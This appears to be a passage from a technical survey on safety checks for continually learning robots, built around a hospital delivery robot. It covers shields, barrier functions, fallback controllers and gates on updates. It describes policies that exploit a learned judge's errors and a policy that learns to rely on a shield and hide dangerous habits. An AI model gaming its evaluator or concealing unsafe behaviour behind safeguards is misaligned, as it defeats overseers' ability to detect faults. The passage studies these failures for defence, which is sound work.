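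Even a fairly accurate judge leaves people with work to do. Suppose it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good runs. If 1% of the 3,000 deliveries fail, it will flag 27 of the 30 failures and about 59 good runs. Staff could review those 86 or so recordings instead of all 3,000, but they would not see the three failures that the judge passed.

The judge's errors become more serious when the robot learns from its verdicts. Training rewards whatever the judge scores highly, so it pushes the policy towards runs that the judge wrongly accepts. Training can also invalidate an alarm's guaranteed error rate. Developers calculate that rate when they set the alarm threshold using past runs with known outcomes, and it holds only while new runs resemble those. Each round of training can change the runs, so developers would have to recalibrate the alarm afterwards.

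Wan and colleagues propose a check that a hospital could use. The testers score the first and the latest policy with the judge that guided the training, then score both again with a panel of judges that played no part in it. They compare the two improvements:

transferred gain = (improvement according to the panel) / (improvement according to the training judge)

If the training judge measures a rise from 80% to 95% and the panel measures a rise from 80% to 86%, the ratio is 6/15, so the panel confirms only 40% of the apparent progress. The panel has to stay outside the training loop for the same reason as the audit scenarios. Its members may also all miss the same failure. For example, if they all judge from the same camera view, none of them can detect whether the blood samples tipped over inside a closed box.

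The survey found no shared benchmark that measures how easily a robot policy can exploit a learned judge. It reports that the agreement rates it collected all come from runs that were not optimised against the judge, so they probably overstate how reliable the judges are as a source of reward.

### Finding a behaviour after the robot has learned it

All these methods need a policy to test. The evolutionary search finds arrangements that make the current robot fail, and the drift measure needs both an old policy and a new one. Engineers can let a simulated copy learn ahead of the real robot, as Biagiola and Tonella did, but what the copy learns in simulation may differ from what the robot will learn from next week's visitors and staff.

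The hospital robot's timetable at least leaves a gap between learning and working. If training ends at midnight and the robot starts work at six, there are six hours to test for bad habits before it enters a corridor, provided somebody can hold the update back. Wang and colleagues' fleet had no such gap because it learned while it worked.

The robot starts work in the morning with any faults the tests missed. The engineers may then learn about a fault only when it causes a failure, as they did with the drip stand outside ward 4. The scenarios they built from that collision came too late to help the patient attached to the stand on Wednesday, but they can protect patients from Thursday onwards.

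## Limiting what the robot may do while it runs

Engineers can check each action just before the robot carries it out and block or replace the unsafe ones, which reduces the danger from faults that testing missed. If the check works for every action the policy could output, testing doesn't have to cover every behaviour the policy might learn, at least for the hazards the check controls.

### The distance a robot needs to stop

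Suppose the hospital robot drives at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It covers v × t while it reacts and v² / (2a) while it brakes:

1 × 0.2 + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 m

An engineer can add a rule outside the policy that applies the brakes as soon as anything ahead is within 0.45 metres plus a margin for measurement errors. The robot then can't drive into a stationary obstacle that its sensors detect in time, whatever the policy has learned. The rule uses only speed and distance, so the nightly training doesn't affect it. Tests of the brakes and the distance sensor stay valid after an update if those parts don't change.

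The rule does not prevent many other hazards. The robot can deliver the wrong drug without touching anything. It can hit a person whom the sensors miss, or one who steps out of a doorway 30 centimetres ahead. Its arm can strike someone while its wheels are stopped.

### How to build a shield

A shield applies the same idea to more complicated rules. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe how a computer can construct one:

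1. Engineers write the safety rules in a formal language, and a program turns them into an automaton, which tracks whether the robot has broken a rule.
2. They build an abstraction, a coarse model of how the surroundings may respond to each action. It may include events that never happen, but it must not leave out any that can.
3. The program combines the two into a game. The surroundings choose the next observation, the robot chooses the next action, and the robot loses if it breaks a rule.
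4. The program calculates the winning region, W, which contains every state from which the robot can avoid losing forever, whatever the surroundings do.
5. While the robot runs, the shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in W.

If g is the current state of the game, l the latest observation and a the proposed action, the condition is:

δ(g, l, a) ∈ W

where δ gives the next state.

The fourth step makes the shield act early enough. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to two litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because six more litres could flow in before the valve can close. A rule that closed the valve at 99 litres would sometimes act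 too late.

A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the policy's choice and replace an unsafe one. The second kind works even if the policy was not designed for a shield. Both kinds interfere as little as possible, in the sense that they block an action only if it could lead to a broken rule in the abstraction.

Alshiekh and colleagues construct the shield from the rules and the abstraction, without using the policy. A shield for a vision-language-action model therefore takes no more computing time than one for a much simpler policy, and engineers don't have to rebuild it after each policy update.

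### Control barrier functions

A shield of this kind works with a finite list of states, but speed and distance vary continuously. For such systems, engineers can use a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a system by the equation ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the control input, such as the acceleration. The engineer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. It is a control barrier function if, in every state x, the inputs available to the robot satisfy:

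sup ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the highest rate of change of h that any available input u can produce. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly well inside the safe set, but not at all at the boundary, where h = 0.

For the hospital robot, let d be the distance to a stationary obstacle and v the speed towards it. A suitable function is h = d − v²/4, the distance that would remain after full braking. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses the simple choice of multiplying h by a constant. If the constant is 1, the condition limits the acceleration a to:

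a ≤ 2h/v − 2

At 1 m/s, the robot may not speed up once the obstacle is 1.25 metres away. It must brake at 1 m/s² or more at 0.75 metres, and at its full 2 m/s² at 0.25 metres. The formula applies to brakes that respond at once, so a reaction time of 0.2 seconds requires at least 20 centimetres of extra margin at this speed.

The function h has to include the speed. If h were only the distance, its rate of change would be −v, which the robot can't alter instantly by braking. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to such methods, requires in general that the rate of change of h depend directly on the control input. More elaborate versions of the method relax this requirement.

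A filter then changes the policy's output as little as possible. If the policy outputs k(x), the filter applies the input u that minimises ½‖u − k(x)‖² while satisfying ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)). For example, if the robot is 0.75 metres from a wall and the policy outputs an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the filter brakes at 1 m/s² instead. If the policy's output would already brake harder than that, the filter leaves it unchanged.

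According to a theorem stated by Ames and colleagues, any sufficiently smooth controller that meets this condition keeps the system in the safe set forever, provided that the system starts there and h has a non-zero gradient at the boundary. If noise or an error in the model pushes the system out, the same controller drives it back. This helps when the boundary is well short of the wall, but if the boundary is the wall itself, the robot has already hit it by the time the controller corrects the error.

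### Handing over to a trusted controller

Engineers can also leave the learned policy in charge until a simple, trusted controller has to take over. They first define the set A of allowed states, then find a smaller set S inside it that the trusted controller never leaves once it has started there. If π is the learned policy and b the trusted controller, the rule is:

use π(x) if every state that could follow it is in S; otherwise use b(x)

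The hospital robot's trusted controller could brake and then stand still. S would contain every combination of speed v and distance d with d ≥ 0.2v + v²/4, which gives the 0.45 metres at full speed.

Finding a trusted controller for the arm is harder. Freezing is reasonable if the arm is holding a box over a counter, but not if the gripper has closed on a visitor's sleeve.

### A neural network that learned in flight

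NASA used a trusted controller in this way in 2006, when a neural network learned to help control a modified F-15 fighter during flight. Engineers deliberately introduced faults, such as freezing one of the tail surfaces, and the network added corrections to a conventional controller's commands. The network ran on a single processor with no backup. Larson, Burken and colleagues write in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the main worry was that the network might suddenly command a large, sustained movement of a control surface.

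The first safety monitor returned control to the conventional system when a quantity such as acceleration left its permitted range. In one simulated fault, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. The engineers then developed a "floating limiter", which let the network's commands change at full speed within a window that slowly followed them. If a command kept moving in one direction, it reached the edge of the window, where the limiter slowed it down and signalled the network to stop learning. If this lasted more than 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the flight computers disengaged the network. With the limiter, the aircraft reached only about 2.3 g in the simulated fault.

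Larson and colleagues tested the limiter by inserting such a fault at half-second intervals throughout each simulated manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. The runs tested the limiter's response to an extreme command, so the results didn't depend on what the network had learned.

In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report that the limiter caused no unnecessary disengagements in normal flying, though it disengaged the network a few times during aggressive manoeuvres. The limiter protected the aircraft from extreme commands but didn't ensure good handling. With a fault in the small forward wings, one pilot found that the network improved the handling, while the other noticed an improvement in pitch but worse handling from side to side. With a frozen tail surface, the network made the aircraft more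 prone to oscillations in pitch.

The limiter controlled how quickly commands could change, which was easier to measure than the forces on the aircraft's structure. The engineers also wanted to monitor those forces directly, but the model needed more memory than the flight computer had, and Bomben and colleagues later concluded that it would have been too inaccurate anyway. The engineers restricted the flights to manoeuvres with a predicted worst-case load of no more than 70% of the design limit, but the measured load on the ailerons still reached 84% at times.

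### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely the harm is, which could leave a robot in a busy corridor with almost no allowed actions. A probabilistic shield instead keeps the total probability of harm within a limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield with a limit of zero can be safe and still allow every safe policy to run unchanged, but that for any limit between zero and one, there are simple systems for which no shield can do both.

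A hospital version of the proof uses two lifts. On each journey, either the service lift or the visitors' lift arrives, with equal probability. The robot can wait for an empty lift, which is safe, or squeeze in, which causes a collision 2% of the time. The hospital accepts a 1% risk per journey. A policy of squeezing into only the service lift, or only the visitors' lift, is within this limit because its risk is 0.5 × 2% = 1%. A policy of squeezing into both has a risk of 2%, which is over the limit.

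When the service lift arrives and the policy proposes squeezing in, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at the visitors' lift. Blocking the action interferes with the first safe policy. If the shield allows the action, it has to block squeezing into the visitors' lift to stay within the limit, which interferes with the second safe policy.

Earlier probabilistic shields assessed each action separately and blocked any that was much riskier than the safest alternative. Heck and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee the total risk stays low, because many small risks can add up. They propose "saturated" shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any additional policy. In the hospital, one such shield would let the robot squeeze into the service lift but never into the visitors' lift.

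A program can build such a shield from experience. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then permits each choice the policy has proposed if the shield as a whole remains safe. It can update the shield only between episodes, which for the hospital robot means between journeys.

The lifts also show why. Suppose the shield updates itself at every step. When the service lift arrives and the policy proposes squeezing in, the shield allows it at once, because adding this one permission to the original shield is safe. If the visitors' lift had arrived instead, the shield would have allowed squeezing into that one for the same reason. Each resulting shield is safe by itself, but the robot can squeeze into whichever lift comes, so the total risk is 2%. If the shield updates only between journeys, it blocks the first attempt and adds the permission afterwards. Later journeys start with that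 permission in place, so the program rejects a request to squeeze into the other lift.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on small simulated tasks, including one in which a drone had to make deliveries on a grid without crashing. The table gives the share of actions each shield allowed for a policy that ignored safety. Without a shield, this policy crashed in 24% of runs.

| Permitted risk of a crash | Classical shield | Shield updated between episodes | Shield built from earlier records |
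|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 21.8% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 25.4% | 25.9% |
| 20% | 20.7% | 53.8% | 65.6% |

The new shields allowed far more actions than the older ones when the permitted risk was high, but hardly more when it was 1%. A hospital that wanted fewer than one injury in a million deliveries would probably gain little from them in a task like this. At the 20% limit, one of the older shields that evaluate each action separately allowed every action, so the risk stayed at 24%.

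### How far the methods scale

All of these shields assume that the engineers know the model completely, including every probability. The largest model in the experiments had about 87,000 states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit that generates the model automatically and calculates the risk of every action in every state, but it does this for simulated grid worlds, where the rules are already in the software, unlike those of a real hospital corridor.

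Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* and find a trade-off between the strength of a guarantee and the size of the system it can cover. Models with a finite list of states can express complicated rules, but the number of states grows very rapidly, and it is usually unrealistic to assume that such a model represents the robot's surroundings faithfully.

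A second family of methods, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, calculates the states from which a continuous system can stay safe despite the worst disturbances. The traditional version uses a grid, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the hospital robot's speed and distance need 10,000 points. An arm with seven joints, each with a position and a speed, would need 10²⁸.

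Barrier functions scale better, and developers can train a neural network to find one. However, training checks the condition only on a finite set of examples, so the learned function may be invalid elsewhere. Some methods follow the training with a formal proof. Monitors that look for signs of failure and stop the robot scale best but offer weaker guarantees. Researchers have used them on real one-armed and two-armed robots.

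Manganaris and colleagues also report that current verification tools often can't analyse modern policies based on transformers or diffusion models. This is a strong reason to check actions rather than the policy, because engineers can use a shield without analysing the network. They still need a model of the robot's body and surroundings, which may be the harder part for the arm.

### When the model or the sensors are wrong

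Every guarantee so far depends on a model. If a freshly polished floor halves the robot's braking deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.70 metres to stop instead of 0.45. If it starts reacting at 0.45 metres, it will hit the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s, even though the rule worked as designed.

Engineers can allow for errors of a known size. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system with disturbances stays within a set somewhat larger than the original safe set. If the original set's boundary is far enough from the wall, the robot can cross that boundary slightly without a collision. Engineers could also use the braking rate for the slipperiest floor in the operating domain.

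A shield can also help reveal errors in its own model. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, an observation that the abstraction rules out proves that the abstraction is wrong. The guarantee no longer applies from then on, so the sensible response is to stop the robot and alert somebody.

Margins don't help if the sensors miss a person entirely. The hospital robot has cameras, so a neural network might have to estimate distances from their images. If the nightly training also changed that network, the distance rule would depend on learning after all. A separate laser scanner with fixed software would avoid this problem, although it might miss a glass door or the overhanging edge of a bed.

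The dependence on models and sensors is therefore a serious limitation, but it also makes the testing problem smaller. With the rule in place, engineers have to test the brakes, the sensors and the rule itself, which stay much the same from one night to the next, rather than how each new policy behaves near obstacles. Modelling the hospital is still difficult, but they no longer have to restart their testing every morning.

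### What the limits cost

A rule that also covers moving people has to be much more cautious. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers 0.98 metres in the 0.7 seconds the robot needs to stop from full speed. The robot therefore has to start braking when the person is 1.43 metres away, and in a corridor two metres wide it would brake for almost everyone. Limiting the robot to 0.3 m/s reduces this distance to 0.57 metres but makes the journey take more than three times as long. At either speed, the rule ensures only that the robot is standing still if the person walks into it.

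Engineers can adjust how early a filter intervenes. If the constant in the barrier example is 4 instead of 1, the robot can hold 1 m/s until it is 0.5 metres from the obstacle instead of 1.25, but it then has to brake more sharply. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents an industrial filter with a single setting for this. A learned approximation can speed up the filter's calculations, but the safety guarantee applies only to the exact version.

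Filters can also leave a robot stuck. If a bed stands between the hospital robot and its goal, the policy may keep commanding forward motion while the filter keeps blocking it. The robot would obey the distance rule but fail to deliver the blood samples. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, as well as cycles in which a system repeats the same movement.

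This loss of performance is easier to accept for some hazards than for others. Slowing down near people may add a few minutes to a delivery, but a rule that assumes the worst about everything the arm might touch could prevent the robot from picking up a box at all.

### What a shield can hide

A shield can also conceal that the policy behind it has become dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to train the robot when the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The first gives the unsafe action the reward for the safe one, so the best policy is likely to include unsafe actions. The hospital robot could learn to drive straight at people because the brakes always stop it in time. The second penalises the unsafe action, which teaches the robot to avoid it but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will. In both cases, the shield has to stay on permanently.

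The delivery success rate wouldn't reveal the problem. The danger would appear when the scanner failed, or when the hospital copied the policy to a robot with weaker brakes.

Engineers can record every intervention and investigate when the number rises. If the shield corrected the robot twice in 100 deliveries last week and 40 times this week, the policy has probably become worse, even if nobody was hurt. The NASA limiter went further. If a command stayed at the limit, it stopped the learning and then disengaged the network. Engineers could also run each new policy for the hospital robot in simulation with the shield switched off.

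Counting interventions can reveal a change in the robot's behaviour only if the shield checks actions after the policy has chosen them. A policy that chooses from a list of safe actions never chooses an unsafe one, so there are no interventions to count. A policy can also learn to stay just inside the limit. A robot that always stops half a metre from patients would trigger few interventions, so the staff might notice the change before the engineers did.

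## Limiting how the robot may change

A shield restricts a robot's actions but not its learning. Engineers can also restrict the learning itself, so that no permitted update can lead the robot to select certain behaviours, whatever experience it collects.

A strong enough restriction would also remove the need to test learning histories. If a limit holds for every policy the training can produce, it holds after any of the 10³⁹ possible months of hospital work, which are too many to run.

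### A box of safe policies

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, prove such a limit in advance for small systems. Their method starts with a policy that is already safe on its present task, and a rule that labels each combination of a state s and an action a:

U(s, a) = 1 if the action could lead to an unsafe state in the next step, and 0 otherwise

A rule classes an action as unsafe if the action has any chance of causing harm. The rule doesn't require a full model of the surroundings. For a robot on a frozen lake, "moving towards a neighbouring hole is unsafe" is enough. A program applies the rule to every state and lists the safety-critical ones, which have at least one unsafe action. The policy counts as safe if its highest-rated action is safe in every safety-critical state.

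The program then looks for a box around the policy's weights. Each weight θᵢ may move away from its original value by up to its own limit αᵢ:

original θᵢ − αᵢ ≤ θᵢ ≤ original θᵢ + αᵢ

The program makes this box as large as it can while keeping every policy inside it safe. Because the box contains infinitely many policies, the program checks them all together with interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers.

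Suppose a tiny policy has to wait or drive on when a person is ahead. It has one sensor reading, which is 2, and two weights, w₁ and w₂. Waiting scores 2 × w₁ × w₂, and driving on always scores 4. The original weights are 1 and 3, so waiting scores 6 and the robot waits. If w₁ may move by 0.1 and w₂ by 0.5, the ranges are:

2 × w₁: from 1.8 to 2.2

2 × w₁ × w₂: from 1.8 × 2.5 = 4.5 to 2.2 × 3.5 = 7.7

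The lowest score for waiting, 4.5, is above 4, so every policy in this box waits. If the limits were twice as wide, the lowest score would be 1.6 × 2 = 3.2, and the box would contain policies that drive at the person.

When there are more than two actions, the program adds up the probabilities that the policy gives to the safe ones. If a state has k safe actions with a total probability above k/(k + 1), the most probable of them has more than 1/(k + 1) and the unsafe actions together have less, so the policy's top action must be safe. With three safe actions out of four, the total must exceed 75%. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a policy that gives one safe action 25% and four unsafe actions 18.75% each would choose the safe action but fail the test.

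Finally, the robot trains on its new task. After every training step, the program moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge. If training raises w₁ from 1.0 to 1.3, the program sets it to 1.1. The proof therefore covers every intermediate version as well as the final one, and the approach works with any learning method that adjusts weights step by step.

### Results on two grid worlds

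Anisimov and colleagues tested this on two simulated grids. In Frozen Lake, an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, the agent must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, and the new task rearranges the apples. They compared the method with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty for changing weights that were important for the old task. A strong enough reward can outweigh this penalty, but training cannot move a weight out of the box.

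The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Grid | Training method | Old task: safety-critical states with a safe choice | Old task: runs without an unsafe move | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | Unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
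| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

The Frozen Lake results show that an average over states can be a poor guide to how often a policy fails. After unrestricted training, the policy still chose safely in 88% of the dangerous states, but the few it got wrong were on its usual route, so nine runs out of ten failed. In Poisoned Apple, policies trained with the two comparison methods also stopped choosing safely in some states, but the agent never reached those states from its normal start. A scenario test from that start would therefore have passed these policies even though they had become less safe.

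The box protects the agent's safety but not its skill. On the old Frozen Lake task, SafeAdapt's average reward fell from 1.00 to 0.90, although the agent never made an unsafe move. On an 8 × 8 lake, its success on the new task was 88%, compared with 100% for the other two methods. A single failed run could explain this gap, so it is only weak evidence of how the loss of performance grows with the size of the problem.

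### What stands between the grid and the hospital

The largest of these lakes has 64 squares. The program has to go through every safety-critical state, which is impossible for a robot that acts on camera images. Somebody also has to write the rule for unsafe actions. "Don't close the gripper on a sleeve" is easy to write, but a program has to recognise sleeves before it can apply the rule to images.

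The rule accounts for only the next step. If the hospital robot is driving at 1 m/s and a bed is 0.3 metres away, braking can no longer prevent a collision, so the state has no safe action. The proof requires a safe action in every safety-critical state, so the rule would have to label the robot's speed as unsafe earlier. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the rule from a shield, which already accounts for several steps ahead. The proof also assumes that the robot always takes its top-rated action, which many vision-language-action models do not.

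Network depth is another obstacle. Interval bound propagation records the range of each value but not how values depend on each other. If one layer produces a number h between 1.8 and 2.2, and the next layer subtracts h from itself, the true result is always 0, but the method calculates a range from −0.4 to 0.4. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the program has to shrink the box of a deep network to keep the proof valid, which leaves less room to learn. The networks in the experiments had two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units. Other methods calculate tighter bounds but take more computing time.

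The guarantee also covers only the hazards of the old task. The agent may still fall into the new lake's holes while it learns where they are. Likewise, a certificate based on the hospital's dry floors would not cover freshly waxed ones.

These limits rule out certifying the hospital robot's whole policy, but it might be possible to certify a small part of it. Suppose a separate network chose between waiting, passing and turning back, using only the corridor width, the robot's speed and the distance to the nearest person, each rounded to one of ten levels. The network would have 1,000 possible inputs, and a program could check them all. The certificate would depend on how accurately the sensors measure those three quantities.

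### Five layers of checks on an update

When engineers can't prove in advance that every policy the robot could learn is safe, they can check each update before the robot uses it. Nguyen and colleagues organise such checks into five layers.

| Layer | What it would do for the hospital robot | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Step-size limit | Reject an update that changes the robot too much in one night | Training methods that keep a policy close to a reference policy |
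| Test in a simulator or world model | Run the new policy in a simulated hospital first | Simulators built from a robot's own scans, and neural networks that predict the results of actions |
| No loss on protected skills | Reject an update that makes the robot worse at avoiding drip stands | No humanoid system known to the survey enforces this |
| Alignment check | Confirm that the robot's goals still match what staff want | Methods for learning people's preferences |
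| Human control | Let staff pause the learning, restore an old version or lock a component | Automatic rule-checking for software agents, which could be adapted for robots |

The first layer is meant to keep changes small enough that the other checks can detect a problem and engineers can reverse it. The survey's main example, CBF-RL, builds a safety constraint into training, and a Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a separate safety filter. This shows that a policy can learn within limits, but not how to cap what a working robot may change overnight. Nguyen and colleagues would also let the cap vary. For example, after a gripper replacement, the robot could make only small changes to its grasping until it had more experience with the new gripper.

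For the second layer, TTT-Parkour shows how quickly engineers can produce a suitable simulation. A humanoid scanned new terrain, software rebuilt the terrain in simulation, and the policy trained on it, all in under ten minutes. But the simulation must also match the real robot's body. If the real gripper wears down while the simulated one stays new, the check becomes less reliable with every month of service.

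Nguyen and colleagues introduce the protected-skill rule, under which no update may lower the score of any skill on a list. The rule is hard to apply because scores vary by chance from one set of tests to the next. Suppose a new policy is exactly as good as the old one, and each of ten protected skills has an independent 50% chance of scoring lower in a fresh set of tests. The new policy would keep or improve all ten scores only about once in 1,000 attempts. Engineers therefore have to tolerate small drops in score, so some small but real losses of skill will pass.

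Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested such a tolerance in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. Their gate runs the old and new versions of a simulated two-armed robot 30 times each, and accepts the new one if its average reward is no more than 10% lower. They damaged 12 candidates by adding random noise to the weights, and the gate rejected all 12. This was almost certain to happen, because the damage lowered the reward by at least 16%. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the candidates they had not damaged. Some of those may really have been worse, since ordinary training can also harm a policy.

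The alignment check is most important when a robot sets its own training goals. In Eureka, which the survey describes, a language model writes reward functions as code. A person can read this code before training starts, which is much easier than finding a changed goal among millions of weights. The reader still has to notice what the reward leaves out.

For the last layer, the survey cites ShieldAgent, which turns written policies into rules and checks a software agent's actions against them, with a recall of 90.1%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a similar program could check proposed updates to a humanoid against robot-safety standards. They also warn that updates that are acceptable individually can destabilise the robot when combined, so engineers have to check them together.

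### What a rule of improvement leaves unchecked

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a working example of an update check. In its system, ROBO-COP, a vision-language model called the orchestrator writes short programs for each task. These programs call either scripted movements or a vision-language-action policy. ROBO-COP collects successful steps, even from failed attempts, and trains a candidate policy when it has enough examples to address a recurring failure.

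The candidate then works on the real task for up to 25 attempts, with the old policy available as a fallback. To adopt it, the system requires that:

- the success rate during the trial is no more than 10 percentage points below the recent rate;
- for each skill that an earlier update targeted, the candidate finishes its calls at a rate no more than 10 points below the old policy's;
- a language model, after reviewing the code, logs and visual judgements, confirms that the candidate performs the new target skills as intended.

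Across ten simulated tasks, ROBO-COP averaged 73.8% success in the final tests, compared with 64.8% for the same system with a frozen policy and 65.8% for retraining on a fixed schedule and adopting every result. ROBO-COP rejected five of its 12 candidate updates. On three real tasks, it raised average success from 38.3% to 50.0%, entirely because one adopted update raised success on one task from 35% to 70%. On another real task, it did not start training. When the researchers forced an update, success was 20% instead of 40%.

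These results are good evidence that checking updates helps a robot do its job. They are weaker evidence that it keeps the robot safe, because the rule protects only part of what the robot could do before. The list of protected skills starts empty and grows only when the system adopts an update. A habit from the original policy, such as steering around drip stands, joins the list only if an update targets it.

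The protection for listed skills is also loose. A skill with fewer than five calls during the trial can't block adoption. With exactly five calls, a skill that used to finish 90% of the time passes if it finishes four, so a candidate whose true rate had fallen to 60% would still pass about a third of the time. A call also counts as finished when the arm stops moving, even if it has achieved nothing. The reviewing model checks for real success, but only in the skills the update was meant to improve.

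A trial would also usually miss rare harm. If a candidate hits something once in 100 attempts, a trial of 25 attempts has a 78% chance of recording no collisions. In a hospital, the robot would make these attempts among patients, so it would need a shield during the trial.

On the three tasks that the original policy could do alone, ROBO-COP averaged 80.0% and the frozen system averaged 89.3%. When taking bananas out of a bin, one of the three tasks, ROBO-COP scored 72% after adopting an update, while the frozen system scored 90%. The updates may not have caused these differences, because each method learned each task only once and scores also differed by ten points on a task where neither system changed its policy. Still, the rule would allow a loss of this kind if it happened in two steps.

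### Frozen cores and removable modules

Engineers can keep a large policy fixed and confine learning to small, removable parts, rather than judge every change to the whole policy. Nguyen and colleagues see this as a trend in recent work. ResFiT, for example, freezes a trained policy and trains a small network that adds a correction to each action. With this method, a humanoid with dexterous hands learned to pass objects from one hand to the other by training on the real robot. If the correction proves harmful, engineers can switch it off and return to the original policy, which is unchanged.

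Behaviour can still change while the core stays frozen. SkillsCrafter adds small sets of extra weights, called low-rank adapters, to a frozen network for each new skill. Over 18 skills it still had 16.0% forgetting, compared with 20.8% for the best alternative. Capping each correction also does not limit the total effect. If a module may add at most 0.1 m/s to the robot's speed, after ten seconds the robot can be a metre further along than under the original policy, perhaps in a doorway instead of in front of it.

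Modules make it easier to find the cause of a new fault. Qin and colleagues froze the part of their system that selects skills and confirmed that its output for 100 fixed test states stayed identical over 20 rounds of learning. Any change in behaviour under the same conditions therefore had to come from the skill modules. Average peak success was 55.6% whether or not the selecting part was frozen, although three training runs per version are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

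### Going back to an earlier version

Restoring a robot's earlier weights may not restore its earlier behaviour. ROBO-COP's orchestrator keeps notes on what works, and while a candidate policy is on trial, these notes record its failures. If the system rejects the candidate but keeps the notes, the orchestrator will go on avoiding the old policy because of the candidate's failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore mark all advice against using the policy as unverified after every decision on a candidate, including a rejection.

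*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with software agents, recommends that developers test their rollback procedure in advance. A rollback may have to restore a snapshot of the memory and compatible versions of other software as well as the old settings. For robots, Gao and colleagues also include the hardware. In their example of a fleet of robots that open vials, engineers release the weights together with the action units, controller settings, firmware and supported hardware versions. Using new weights with an old convention for actions could turn a useful correction into an unintended movement. After a rollback, each robot must pass a calibration check and a physical test before it returns to work.

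They also recommend trying a new release on a few supervised robots first, while others keep running the old one for comparison. Engineers should break down the results by hardware, because the fleet's average performance can rise even if robots with one version of the gripper get worse. *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing successive robot policies, compares each candidate with its predecessor and recommends whether to deploy it, hold it, roll back or collect more data. A human operator makes the final decision.

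A person or an automatic check also has to notice that a rollback is needed. Qin and colleagues tested an automatic trigger that restores the previous version when performance falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught nine of 12 damaged versions and raised no false alarms. All three misses came from the same training run, where the drops in performance were close to the threshold. By the time such a trigger fires, the robot has already worked with the bad version, and Gao and colleagues point out that a rollback cannot recover a spilled sample.

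### Rechecking the monitor and the fallback

An update to the robot can make a safety monitor less effective even if the monitor itself doesn't change. Suppose the hospital robot fails in 100 of 1,000 deliveries. In 80 it drops the box, which the monitor always detects, and in 20 it puts the box down at a dangerous tilt, which the monitor detects half the time. The monitor therefore detects 90 of the 100 failures. If an update then stops the robot from dropping boxes, only the 20 tilted boxes remain. The monitor detects ten of them, so its detection rate falls from 90% to 50%.

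*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) studies this kind of shift with a simulated arm that stacks cubes or places them in a tray. After every 100 attempts, the policy learns from the attempts that a filter accepted, while the simulator keeps a separate record of what happened. The hospital's engineers would need a separate record too, which could come from people inspecting a random sample of deliveries after each update.

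More data doesn't correct an evaluator that systematically overrates updates. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* simulates this problem. When the evaluator's bias was 0.25, a simple adoption rule accepted a harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, and increasing the sample size from 5,000 to 80,000 made no difference. When the bias was 0.10, the rule accepted no harmful updates. The paper's stricter rule accepted none at either level, but with the smallest samples it often failed to accept useful updates.

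The fallback also needs a fresh check, because updates can change the timing of the whole system, as Han and colleagues point out. If the hospital robot's new policy uses more of a shared computer's capacity and the braking rule reacts in 0.3 seconds instead of 0.2, the stopping distance at 1 m/s grows from 0.45 to 0.55 metres, so the unchanged rule intervenes ten centimetres too late.

### How small permitted steps add up

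Many of these checks compare a new version with the one just before it. Each change can look harmless even as the robot becomes very different from the version that engineers originally tested.

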